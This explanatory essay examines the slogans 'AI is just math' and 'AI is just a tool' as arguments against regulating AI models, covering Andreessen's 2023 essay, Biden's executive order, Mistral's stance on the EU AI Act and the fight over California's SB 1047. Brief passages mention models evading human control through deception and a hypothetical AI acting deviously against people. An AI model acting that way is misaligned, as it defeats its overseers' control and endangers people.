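# "AI is just math" and "just a tool": arguments against regulating AI models

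## What do people mean when they say AI is just math or just a tool?

Since 2023 some investors, technology companies and public officials, chiefly in the United States, have used the slogans "AI is just math" and "AI is just a tool" to oppose laws that would place legal duties on AI developers. The best-known target was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. People who say AI is just math object that such laws regulate mathematics, while people who say it is just a tool object that the laws punish a neutral instrument for what its users do. Together, the two slogans stand for at least five different arguments.

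### What a model is

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

Programmers build an AI model by letting an algorithm adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on examples. The weights determine how the model behaves, whereas ordinary software follows explicit instructions that programmers write. Jeremy Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) prints the first ten weights of Llama 3 70b, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The list starts 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012, −0.0016, and the model has about 70 billion weights in all. The code that uses them is fewer than 300 lines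 long. It turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by the weights, adds up the results, makes small changes such as replacing negative numbers with zeros, and repeats these steps many times. The final numbers determine the next word.

A toy model with two weights shows how training works. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.1, the output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.7. If the right answer is 1, the training algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Weights of 0.52 and −0.07 give 1.04 − 0.21 = 0.83, which is closer. A real training run starts from random weights and repeats this step an enormous number of times. For a language model, the right answer is usually the next word of some existing text. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds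 of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

An AI model is mathematics in the sense that it consists of stored numbers and a procedure for multiplying them. Supporters of regulation can accept this without changing their position.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

Suppose a company trains a model and builds a chatbot on it, and a swindler uses the chatbot to write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings. Under use-level regulation, prosecutors charge the swindler with fraud, perhaps under a statute that adds a penalty for using AI. Model-level regulation applies to the company before anyone has written a letter, and might require it to test what the model can do, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents, however customers later use the product.

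Each approach has a respectable case. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, summarise it, advocates of use-level rules want developers to have the freedom to experiment without licences and technical standards. Advocates of model-level rules want to concentrate the burden on a few developers, so that everyone else can use AI as they see fit. (Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves prefer to regulate the large companies as companies, with spending on research or computing as the trigger.)

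A model-level law has to specify which models it covers. Legislators usually want to cover frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, but there is no agreed measure of capability that a court could apply, so they have turned to counting the arithmetic used in training. One multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP; the toy calculation above took three. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, and a compute threshold is a legal cut-off that applies duties to models above a stated total. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations. SB 1047 had one at 10^26, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) presents the threshold as a simple but imprecise proxy: models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, so a high total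 identifies a model that deserves closer scrutiny.

Computer speed is measured in operations per second, and people on several sides of the dispute confuse it with the total number of operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan give SB 1047's limit as 10^26 operations "per second". So does a Q&A with Anjney Midha published by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that campaigned most prominently against the bill. The bill's limit was on the total. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need a little under four months.

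### The missing premise

"An AI model is mathematics" describes what models are made of. To conclude from this that legislatures should not regulate AI models, a speaker needs a second premise about what law may govern, which the slogan does not include.

Hardly anyone could accept that no law may govern anything that consists of mathematics, since usury laws cap interest rates and tax inspectors penalise false sums, so people who seriously say "AI is just math" must mean something narrower. Howard gives an unusually explicit version. He argues that weights sitting on a disk do nothing, and that running the code only turns one list of numbers into another. In his view, harm becomes possible when somebody deploys a system by connecting the model's outputs to people or machines. He concludes that legislators should regulate the deployment of systems but not the release of weights. That conclusion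 depends on his description of the weights and also on the premise that law should apply at the point where harm can first occur. Howard adds that people can use the numbers to do harm.

Calling a model "just a tool" also doesn't settle whether the makers of tools, their users, or both should be responsible for them.

### Five arguments

The five arguments supply different missing premises, and the meaning of "math" varies among them. The word can mean something without a mind, a body of published knowledge, a form of expression, or an amount of arithmetic.

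The deflation argument uses "just math" and "just a tool" to mean that AI has no mind. It holds that only something with wants of its own could turn on people. Animals have wants because evolution equipped them for a struggle to survive, but a program has no such history and is not alive, so no program will turn on people. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a16z, gave the argument its most quoted wording in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he wrote that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". The argument counts against a law only if legislators should limit themselves to dangers that can actually arise, and if the law in question rests on a fear of rogue machines. It does not cover the danger from people who use AI, and Andreessen grants in the same essay that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things.

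For that danger he and his colleagues rely on neutrality, the view that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself. The same model will draft an honest sales letter or a fraudulent one, depending on who asks. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an article for a16z, compares the model to a hammer. The law holds someone who attacks with a hammer responsible, and no separate body of law tells manufacturers how to make hammers. He adds that American lawmakers placed no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, while anyone who used them to break the law remained liable. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, puts models in the same class as databases and asks for "zero liability at the model layer". These arguments assume that duties and penalties should fall on whoever chooses to do wrong, and that the maker of a general-purpose tool has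 made no such choice. Someone who accepts all of this can still think AI is extremely dangerous.

The futility argument holds that governments cannot stop AI from spreading, whoever is to blame for its harms. Andreessen contrasts AI with plutonium, which is scarce and which governments can guard. He describes AI as "math and code", which thousands of free courses and papers teach and which open-source programmers give away. Nobody can take back a published method, and much the same holds for published weights. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and Howard points out that no technical means exists to confine a released model to a chosen group. To stop the spread, a government would have to watch every computer, which Andreessen thinks no free society would survive. The case against legislation also depends on the premise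 that a legislature should not pass a rule it cannot enforce, or can enforce only by doing more damage than the rule prevents.

The liberty argument is that people have a right to write, publish and use mathematics and code. In the United States, its proponents usually appeal to the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. A simple version extends court decisions that treat computer source code as speech. Lawfare reported that a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited those decisions when it warned that export controls on the publication of model weights might be unconstitutional. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to a federal agency, also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

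*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) gives a more elaborate version of the argument. Paradis argues that the texts that go into a language model are speech, and that selecting and arranging them is editorial judgment, which the Constitution also protects. Because the weights encode the result, he concludes that they deserve at least as much protection as the texts and the editorial judgment combined. The legal premise is that government may restrict protected expression only if the restriction passes strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. This version hardly depends on the weights being mathematical. Paradis regards them as data that represent speech, and he separates them from the algorithms that run on them, which he thinks governments may regulate more freely.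 For a model of protein folding or the game of Go, he assumes only the protection that scientific data ordinarily has.

Montana's legislature wrote a broader form of the premise into statute. The Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) derives "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools" from the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. The code's operative section, *Right to compute* (2025), allows restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if they are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Montana uses the word "tool" to justify protecting the owner's freedom rather than to excuse the maker, as the neutrality argument does.

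Overbreadth is a complaint about drafting. All computing consists of operations, and operations get cheaper every year, so a rule written in terms of computation will come to cover work that its drafters never meant to include. The complaint assumes that a statute should burden only the activity that justifies it. In a crude version of the argument, the interviewer in a16z's interview with Midha says that an Apple Macintosh G4 of the 1990s would have fallen under the bill as a national security threat. This mistakes the bill's threshold, which is a total number of operations, for a speed. Midha makes the better argument that falling costs will push more and more models, including those of small developers, above any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number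 of models crossing each threshold growing every year.

### Why refuting one leaves the others

Each argument has its own premise about law, so each is open to a different kind of reply. If a court ruled that weights are not speech, the liberty argument would lose its constitutional basis, but a compute threshold could still be badly drawn. If legislators then redrafted the threshold to cover only the models they had in mind, the overbreadth complaint would be answered, but a critic could still call the rule unenforceable. If inspectors showed that they could enforce it by tracking the few data centres large enough for the biggest training runs, the critic could still argue, on grounds of neutrality, that the rule targets the wrong people.

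People in the dispute hold some of these arguments without the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that compute thresholds cover the wrong set of models, yet they want a law aimed at the largest developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* treats training compute as a useful first filter despite its own projections. Paradis would demand strict scrutiny for laws on the size or distribution of language models, but he accepts that government could prohibit AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs. Howard would regulate deployed systems, including those a developer runs inside its own company, but not model weights. His proposal would therefore bind more people than the end users Perault and Midha focus on.

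Deflation and neutrality are the hardest pair to separate, because a machine that pursued its own aims would seem to be more than a tool. But proving that a machine had such aims would not settle who should bear the legal duties. A dog has a will of its own, and when it bites someone, the law commonly holds the owner responsible rather than the breeder.

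## How did the argument enter the debate over AI law?

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, when policymakers in Washington were discussing licences for AI developers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recommended a licensing regime for systems above a certain capability (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). Within six months, Andreessen's firm and its allies were using parts of the essay's argument to oppose a presidential order, and a French start-up was making a closely related argument about the European Union's AI Act.

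### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen begins by defining AI as mathematics and software code used to teach computers to understand and produce knowledge much as people do. He adds that it is a program like any other, which people own and control. Nobody disputes the ownership, but his opponents fear that developers will build systems they cannot control. He includes control in the definition without arguing for it.

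The toaster comparison comes later, in the passage on extinction, where Andreessen also calls the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone "a conspiracy theory about math and code". He complains that people who hold this fear name no observation that would prove them wrong, and that some of them have called for extreme measures, up to airstrikes on data centres. The first complaint is fair to make against any forecast of catastrophe, but the second has no bearing on whether the forecast is true.

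Much of his case against regulation does not depend on any claim about mathematics. He borrows the economists' story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. Under Prohibition, sincere reformers campaigned for the ban on alcohol and smugglers got rich from it. In the AI debate, he casts worried researchers as the Baptists, and chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors as the bootleggers. He is alleging regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some firms in it, shape rules for their own benefit. Licences for language models can protect incumbents in the same way as licences in other trades, such as hairdressing.

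The essay ends by proposing that large companies and start-ups build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, with no government protection from competition for the large ones. Open-source AI would face no regulatory barriers. Governments would work with companies to use AI for defensive purposes, and the United States and its allies would aim to dominate the technology before China does. Andreessen thinks that criminal law already covers nearly all misuse, including hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon, and that legislators can ban any harmful use that is still legal.

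Andreessen's proposal is almost entirely use-level regulation. He wants to prevent crimes as well as prosecute them, but he would do so through better defences and place no duty on the developer. The plan therefore depends on defenders getting the new tools, and using them well, before attackers do.

In arguing against official pressure on what chatbots may say, Andreessen predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which fits poorly with his comparison of AI to a toaster. He concludes that governments and activists must not decide what AI says. A reader who accepted the prediction might equally want some check on the companies that train the models.

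A few weeks later he defended the essay in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Asked why he was so dismissive of the danger, he answered as an engineer that AI is "math and code", mostly matrix multiplication and linear algebra, and that anyone can buy a textbook that explains it. He argued that people built AI to be a tool, so it contains what they design into it. Engineers should therefore build it, test it, find the risks and contain them, as they always have.

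The textbook explains the arithmetic, but no engineer chooses the weights, so someone can understand every operation a model performs and still not know what it will do when a user asks for something new. Testing can reduce that uncertainty, as Andreessen says, but then the dispute is over who must test and when, which is largely what model-level laws address.

The interviewer also asked Andreessen to meet his own demand for a testable hypothesis. Andreessen said he would change his mind if a system woke up one day and began doing devious things it had decided on for itself. His half-joking examples were an AI that built its own chip plants and one that hired a hitman to kill him. This is a real test, but legislators could hardly use it, because the harm would be done before they had the result.

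Andreessen was more open to restricting hardware than his slogan suggests. If there were a way to keep China some years behind in advanced chips, he said, "fair enough", though he doubted that export controls would hold. By March 2024 he was posting that restricting AI means restricting "math, software, and chips", as Fortune (2024) reported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, replied that November that a brain is also just mathematics, since a neuron adds up signals and fires, and that by this reasoning nobody need have feared Hitler. His reply refutes the inference that AI is harmless because it is math, but it doesn't address Andreessen's complaints about regulatory capture and enforcement.

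### The executive order of October 2023

The essay did not target a particular rule, but there was one to target after 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, and directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The order counted one as dual-use if it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

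Officials could not tell from that definition alone which companies had to report, so the order set temporary thresholds. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers of these models had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, who held the weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from attackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Before the government issued guidance on such tests, developers had to report the results of any relevant tests they had chosen to run.

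Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The requirement covered clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and a data-centre network above a minimum speed. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster exactly at the 10^20 cut-off would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26-operation cut-off for models.

These provisions did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model, limit the size of models, or make developers liable for what users did. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani judged the order good news on balance for people who want model weights to be public. They opposed licensing because enforcing it would require ever more draconian surveillance as training got cheaper, and they were relieved that the order did not include it. Every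 open model at the time fell well below the threshold. If anything, the researchers wanted more disclosure, because companies had to report to the government but had to tell the public almost nothing.

They still had doubts about the threshold. Someone could cheaply change a released model's behaviour by training it a little further, and would not have to report anything. Some developers might keep their training runs just below the threshold. They also saw that a register of large training runs could lead to licensing, which is the most reasonable form of the fear that a16z and its allies expressed about the order.

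Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division and was a board partner at a16z, answered within days in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, a post in his newsletter, Hardcore Software. He asks readers to imagine that officials in the 1970s, worried that electronic calculators would outdo human mathematicians, had capped the speed of microprocessors or the size of the numbers they could compute. In another example, only IBM may build large databases, under rules that IBM helped write.

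The comparison shows how odd it is to base a legal duty on an amount of arithmetic. But the officials in his story impose caps, which Biden's order did not. A comparable rule in the 1970s would have required a chipmaker to report to the Commerce Department. That would have been a nuisance and possibly a bad idea, but it would not have stopped the microprocessor.

Sinofsky is more persuasive about fixed numbers. He writes that a regulator looking at early spreadsheets might have taken 255 rows for a natural limit, when it was only a consequence of the small integers that processors of the day could handle. Such limits go out of date in a few years, and programmers find ways around them in the meantime. He counts the old rules on the length of encryption keys among them. The order did require the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly, but that meets his objection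 only if the department does so. Narayanan and colleagues, who liked the order far better than he did, also thought it unlikely that any criterion chosen in advance could pick out the risky models.

Other parts of the post are weaker. Sinofsky points out that the order's definition of AI would cover a spreadsheet that recommends buying or selling a share. It probably would, but the reporting duties depended on the much narrower definition of a dual-use model. He also admits that he has no idea where the figure of 10^26 came from, then guesses that the companies testifying before Congress proposed numbers that would not interfere with their own plans. He offers no evidence for this guess, even though his overall charge against the order is regulatory capture.

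His objection to using executive orders has held up better. He argues that they don't get the scrutiny a bill gets in Congress, and that each new president reverses the last one's orders, which makes them a poor foundation for an industry that plans years ahead.

Andreessen Horowitz focused on defending open-source models. Its two founders signed an open letter to Biden on the subject. In December 2023 Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, gave the Senate a statement for its forum on AI risk. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) warned against "AI doomerism" and argued that a ban on open-source AI would make software less secure, hand control to a few corporations and shut universities out of research. Casado also told the senators that the industry had solved the "black box" problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, told Axios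 (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

The order neither banned open-source models nor proposed to. Its section on public weights acknowledged both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, did so in 2024. It looked at marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what existing technology already allows, and found too little evidence to justify restricting weights. It advised the government to keep the option open for future models. The process that Horowitz had called captured had, for the time being, produced a result close to what a16z wanted on the issue it cared about most.

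President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. His own order of June 2026 revived the idea that the government should see powerful models early, but made this voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government access 30 days before public release and explicitly rules out licences and preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

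### Mistral and the AI Act

European negotiators were arguing over whether their law should cover models at all. The European Commission had drafted the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law that imposed more duties for more dangerous uses, so software that screens job applicants would be subject to many more than a video game. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the developers of foundation models, regardless of which products used the models.

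Mistral was then a few weeks old. Arthur Mensch had founded it in Paris with two other researchers, and it released its first open-weight model that September. Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022, joined the company as an adviser and shareholder. He helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness, and he said publicly that the Act could kill Mistral. He and Mensch both sat on the French government's committee on generative AI. Critics concluded that he had steered French policy. He had access to the government, and its position came to resemble his, but it badly wanted a national AI champion and might well have reached the same position without him.

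In November 2023 the negotiators were nearing a compromise that would have put the heaviest duties on the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper objecting to binding rules for foundation models of any size. They argued that the risk lies in the applications of AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, under which developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Breaches would carry no penalties at first, but repeated breaches might lead to sanctions.

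In a post on X that month, Mensch denied that Mistral was trying to block regulation. He wanted binding law for products and thought voluntary commitments worth little, so his position differed somewhat from the three governments' paper. He opposed regulating an "engine" apart from any use. Nobody regulates the C programming language because people can write malware in it, he argued; the law bans malware, and engineers strengthen the networks. He considered a language model a more abstract way to program a computer, and saw nothing in the behaviour of such models that called for a different kind of law. He complained that the draft had come to treat some linear transformations as dangerous once there were enough of them.

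That last remark is the "just math" argument in mathematical language, but most of the post is about neutrality. The post also explains how safety requirements would reach the model through the market, which Andreessen's essay does not. If the law makes the seller of a medical assistant prove that the product is safe, the seller will demand a model with controlled outputs, and developers will compete to supply one.

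The mechanism works only when there is a seller with something to lose. A criminal who downloads a model's weights to write malware sells no product and demands no safety features from anyone. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, pointed out at the time that the mechanism would burden honest sellers. A small company that builds on somebody else's model would be responsible for compliance, although it can neither see how the developer trained the model nor fix it. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the Act, said more bluntly that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest.

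The comparison with C also becomes less accurate as models improve. A compiler, the program that turns C into instructions for the machine, only translates what the programmer has written, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to write malware. A language model can supply some of the missing knowledge, and better models supply more. Later models could therefore falsify Mensch's 2023 claim about how models behave.

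The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 covered models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models released under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's figure, but the developer may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,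 whichever is higher. Developers do not need a licence to train a model.

Mensch lost the main argument, since the Act regulates AI models themselves, but he did better on the details. He had written that if there had to be a category of dangerous models, the least absurd way to define it would be testing after training, and the next least absurd would be a compute threshold. He had also said Biden's order was at least clear, while the draft he was attacking had no criterion. The Act's exemptions for open-weight models also suited his company, which gave its models away.

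Days after the deal, Mistral announced a large investment round led by Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also took a small stake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said the talk of protecting European champions now looked like a front for American technology companies. The investments gave Andreessen Horowitz and Microsoft an interest in Mistral's success, but they are not evidence that either firm wrote Mistral's arguments. Mensch had enough reasons of his own to dislike the draft.

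The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Mensch called the law workable that year, and Mistral, whose adviser had said that the Act could kill the company, signed the code of practice that the Commission had published to help developers comply. But Mensch also signed a letter in which European executives asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main obligations.

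In 2023 Mensch wrote that nothing in the models' behaviour justified treating them differently from programming languages such as C. In 2026 he told the French parliament that current models can orchestrate cyberattacks. No programming language can do that. He could still maintain that the law should punish the attacker and not the developer, as it does with C, but he would need a different reason from the one he gave in 2023.

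## How was the argument used against California's SB 1047?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Investors organised against it mostly after that vote. In June, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches very young start-ups, began telling founders and legislators that the bill would punish the makers of a tool for other people's crimes. Midha said that founders and investors felt blindsided. Wiener replied that he had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023. When Andreessen Horowitz formally set out its objections in August, they were mainly about the bill's drafting and constitutionality.

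### What the bill required

Wiener and the legislature's committees rewrote the bill several times between February and August, so opponents and supporters were sometimes describing different texts.

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to match the leading models on standard tests, however little it had cost. By late June, the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, which means training it further on new data, became a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. In August, the legislature added the requirement that the fine-tuning cost at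 least $10 million.

Under the February text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer who could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers could train their models only with safeguards in place and only if no unreasonable risk remained. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, also described assessing a model before training it as confusing. The committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model then had the same duties.

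The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered only "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person would have committed a crime by doing the same thing, and other harms of comparable severity.

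The bill also contained a test of marginal risk. Under the February version, a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be much harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee thought this too generous. It pointed out that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the law, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The final text had three narrower exclusions: harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harms from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the danger, and harms that the developer's work on the model had not caused or materially enabled.

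Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its tests for critical harms, how those tests accounted for later changes to the model, and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts redacted and give the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This ban went beyond a duty to test and report, but developers did not need approval to train or release a model.

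In February, the shutdown duty covered all copies and derivatives of a model on computers in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone who had downloaded it. The final version was much narrower, covering the training run and the models and copies that the developer controlled.

The bill's audit requirements became stricter. The first version left the use of outside auditors largely to the developer. In June the Assembly committee required a certificate from an accredited auditor starting in 2028, and the final text required an independent audit every year starting in January 2026. The bill also required a senior officer to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, and the developer to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have to check who their customers were. Employees who reported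 dangers would be protected from retaliation.

Only the attorney general could sue to enforce the bill's new duties on developers. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A court could also award damages and issue orders. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the last large set of changes. These amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, removed the penalty of perjury, and abolished the proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.

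### What a16z said in June and in August

Midha made the campaign's clearest claim that models are neutral in his interview of 19 June. He called them "neutral pieces of technology", and on that premise he compared them to databases and demanded zero liability. He conceded that models may let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but he thought the methods, such as targeted phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, were the same as before. He considered it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, and he wanted the government to pursue malicious users and invest in defensive AI.

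Midha's examples are a poor match for the bill. SB 1047 would have covered phishing or a deepfake only if it led to a catastrophe. The first harm on the bill's list was a weapon of mass destruction. Midha discusses such weapons only as something a rogue model might produce, and doesn't address the more plausible risk that a person might build one with a model's help.

His case hardly involves mathematics. He explains what a floating-point operation is, then compares the operations used to train a model to the steel used to make a car. In both cases, he argues, a regulator can use the amount to estimate the product's size but not to learn what it can do. This is an objection to the bill's compute threshold, and someone who wanted a much stricter law could also make it.

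On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He accused them of distorting the bill in their claims about prison, open-source models and companies leaving the state. He also complained that neither had sent him detailed proposals or offered a realistic alternative for dealing with the risks. He wrote that the large laboratories had already promised to test their models and that the bill would make that promise binding.

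The reply came on 2 August in a 14-page letter from Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer. a16z (2024) described itself as an investor in nearly 100 AI development firms and set out seven objections:

- shifting thresholds would bring in start-ups;
- criminal penalties would deter innovation;
- the bill created new civil liability;
- it would hurt California's economy;
- its terms were vague;
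- the shutdown duty was excessive;
- and the bill favoured closed models over open ones.

Before these came two constitutional arguments and a claim that the bill was unnecessary.

Ramaswamy uses neither slogan in the letter. He does not call AI mathematics, describe models as neutral, or ask for zero liability. He uses the word "tools" once, to warn that the bill's definition of AI might cover "a wide array of ordinary tools". He comes closest to Midha's position when he notes that federal law already criminalizes creating weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks. He objects to a law that targets AI technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct".

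That passage supports his argument from the Commerce Clause, the part of the US Constitution that courts read as limiting state burdens on interstate trade. Under the test he cites, a state law is unconstitutional if those burdens substantially exceed its local benefits. Ramaswamy rates the benefits to California as "essentially nil", partly because existing law already forbids the harms. But the federal crimes he lists apply to the attacker, while SB 1047 was meant to make a model less useful to an attacker. Anyone who thinks that precaution is worth having will rate the benefit well above nil, which makes the constitutional argument much weaker.

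He also writes that American regulation usually begins when a company deploys technology to consumers, and that before then firms have been free to research and publish. This is closer to Howard's position than to Midha's. A law that applied only from deployment could still place heavy duties on a company such as OpenAI, which sells access to its own models. Part of SB 1047 would also have fit this approach, since its ban on unreasonable risk took effect when a developer released a model or put it to use.

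The change of emphasis from June to August shows that a16z could make a long case against the bill without either slogan, and several of its points were good. It doesn't show that the firm had given up on neutrality, since Ramaswamy was a lawyer answering a senator's legal claims, while Midha was talking to founders on a podcast.

### What the other opponents argued

Y Combinator used the tool argument most directly. It told legislators that responsibility for misuse should rest with "those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", according to the passage reprinted in Geek News Central's *'Little Tech' Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024). About 140 AI start-ups signed its letter. The firm also objected to the bill's threshold, shutdown duty and threat of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce, discussing open models, also wrote that liability should rest with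 the user who meant to do harm.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave a fuller version in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He distinguished a technology, such as an electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that legislators should regulate applications, some of which are risky, as in healthcare, and that no builder of a general model can ensure that nobody will use it to do $500 million of damage. In a second piece, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he objected to the bill's drafting, an objection that does not depend on the distinction between technology and applications. The bill required "appropriate" protection against sophisticated attackers, but leading researchers did not agree on what was appropriate, and developers would have to swear that they had complied.

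Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in posts on X. He wanted regulators to control applications and leave the basic technology alone, and he thought that liability for other people's uses would end open-source AI. The National Venture Capital Association also asked for rules on specific high-risk applications. NVCA (2024) argued from cost and legal uncertainty and did not claim that models are neutral.

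The large companies mostly objected on grounds of business and jurisdiction. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes a letter in which Meta told lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation in California. Google predicted that the state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the security risks of frontier models, which is an objection to the choice of regulator rather than to regulating models. The industry was also divided, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

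Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote against the bill in Fortune that August. She too objected to holding the original developer responsible for later misuse, because no developer can foresee every use of a model. She was mainly concerned about universities and small firms, which depend on models that large companies give away. She expected those companies to release fewer models if they remained responsible for modified copies.

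Some opponents played down the danger. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill targeted theoretical and cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own. If that was right, a safety law would have little to prevent, regardless of who was responsible for any harm.

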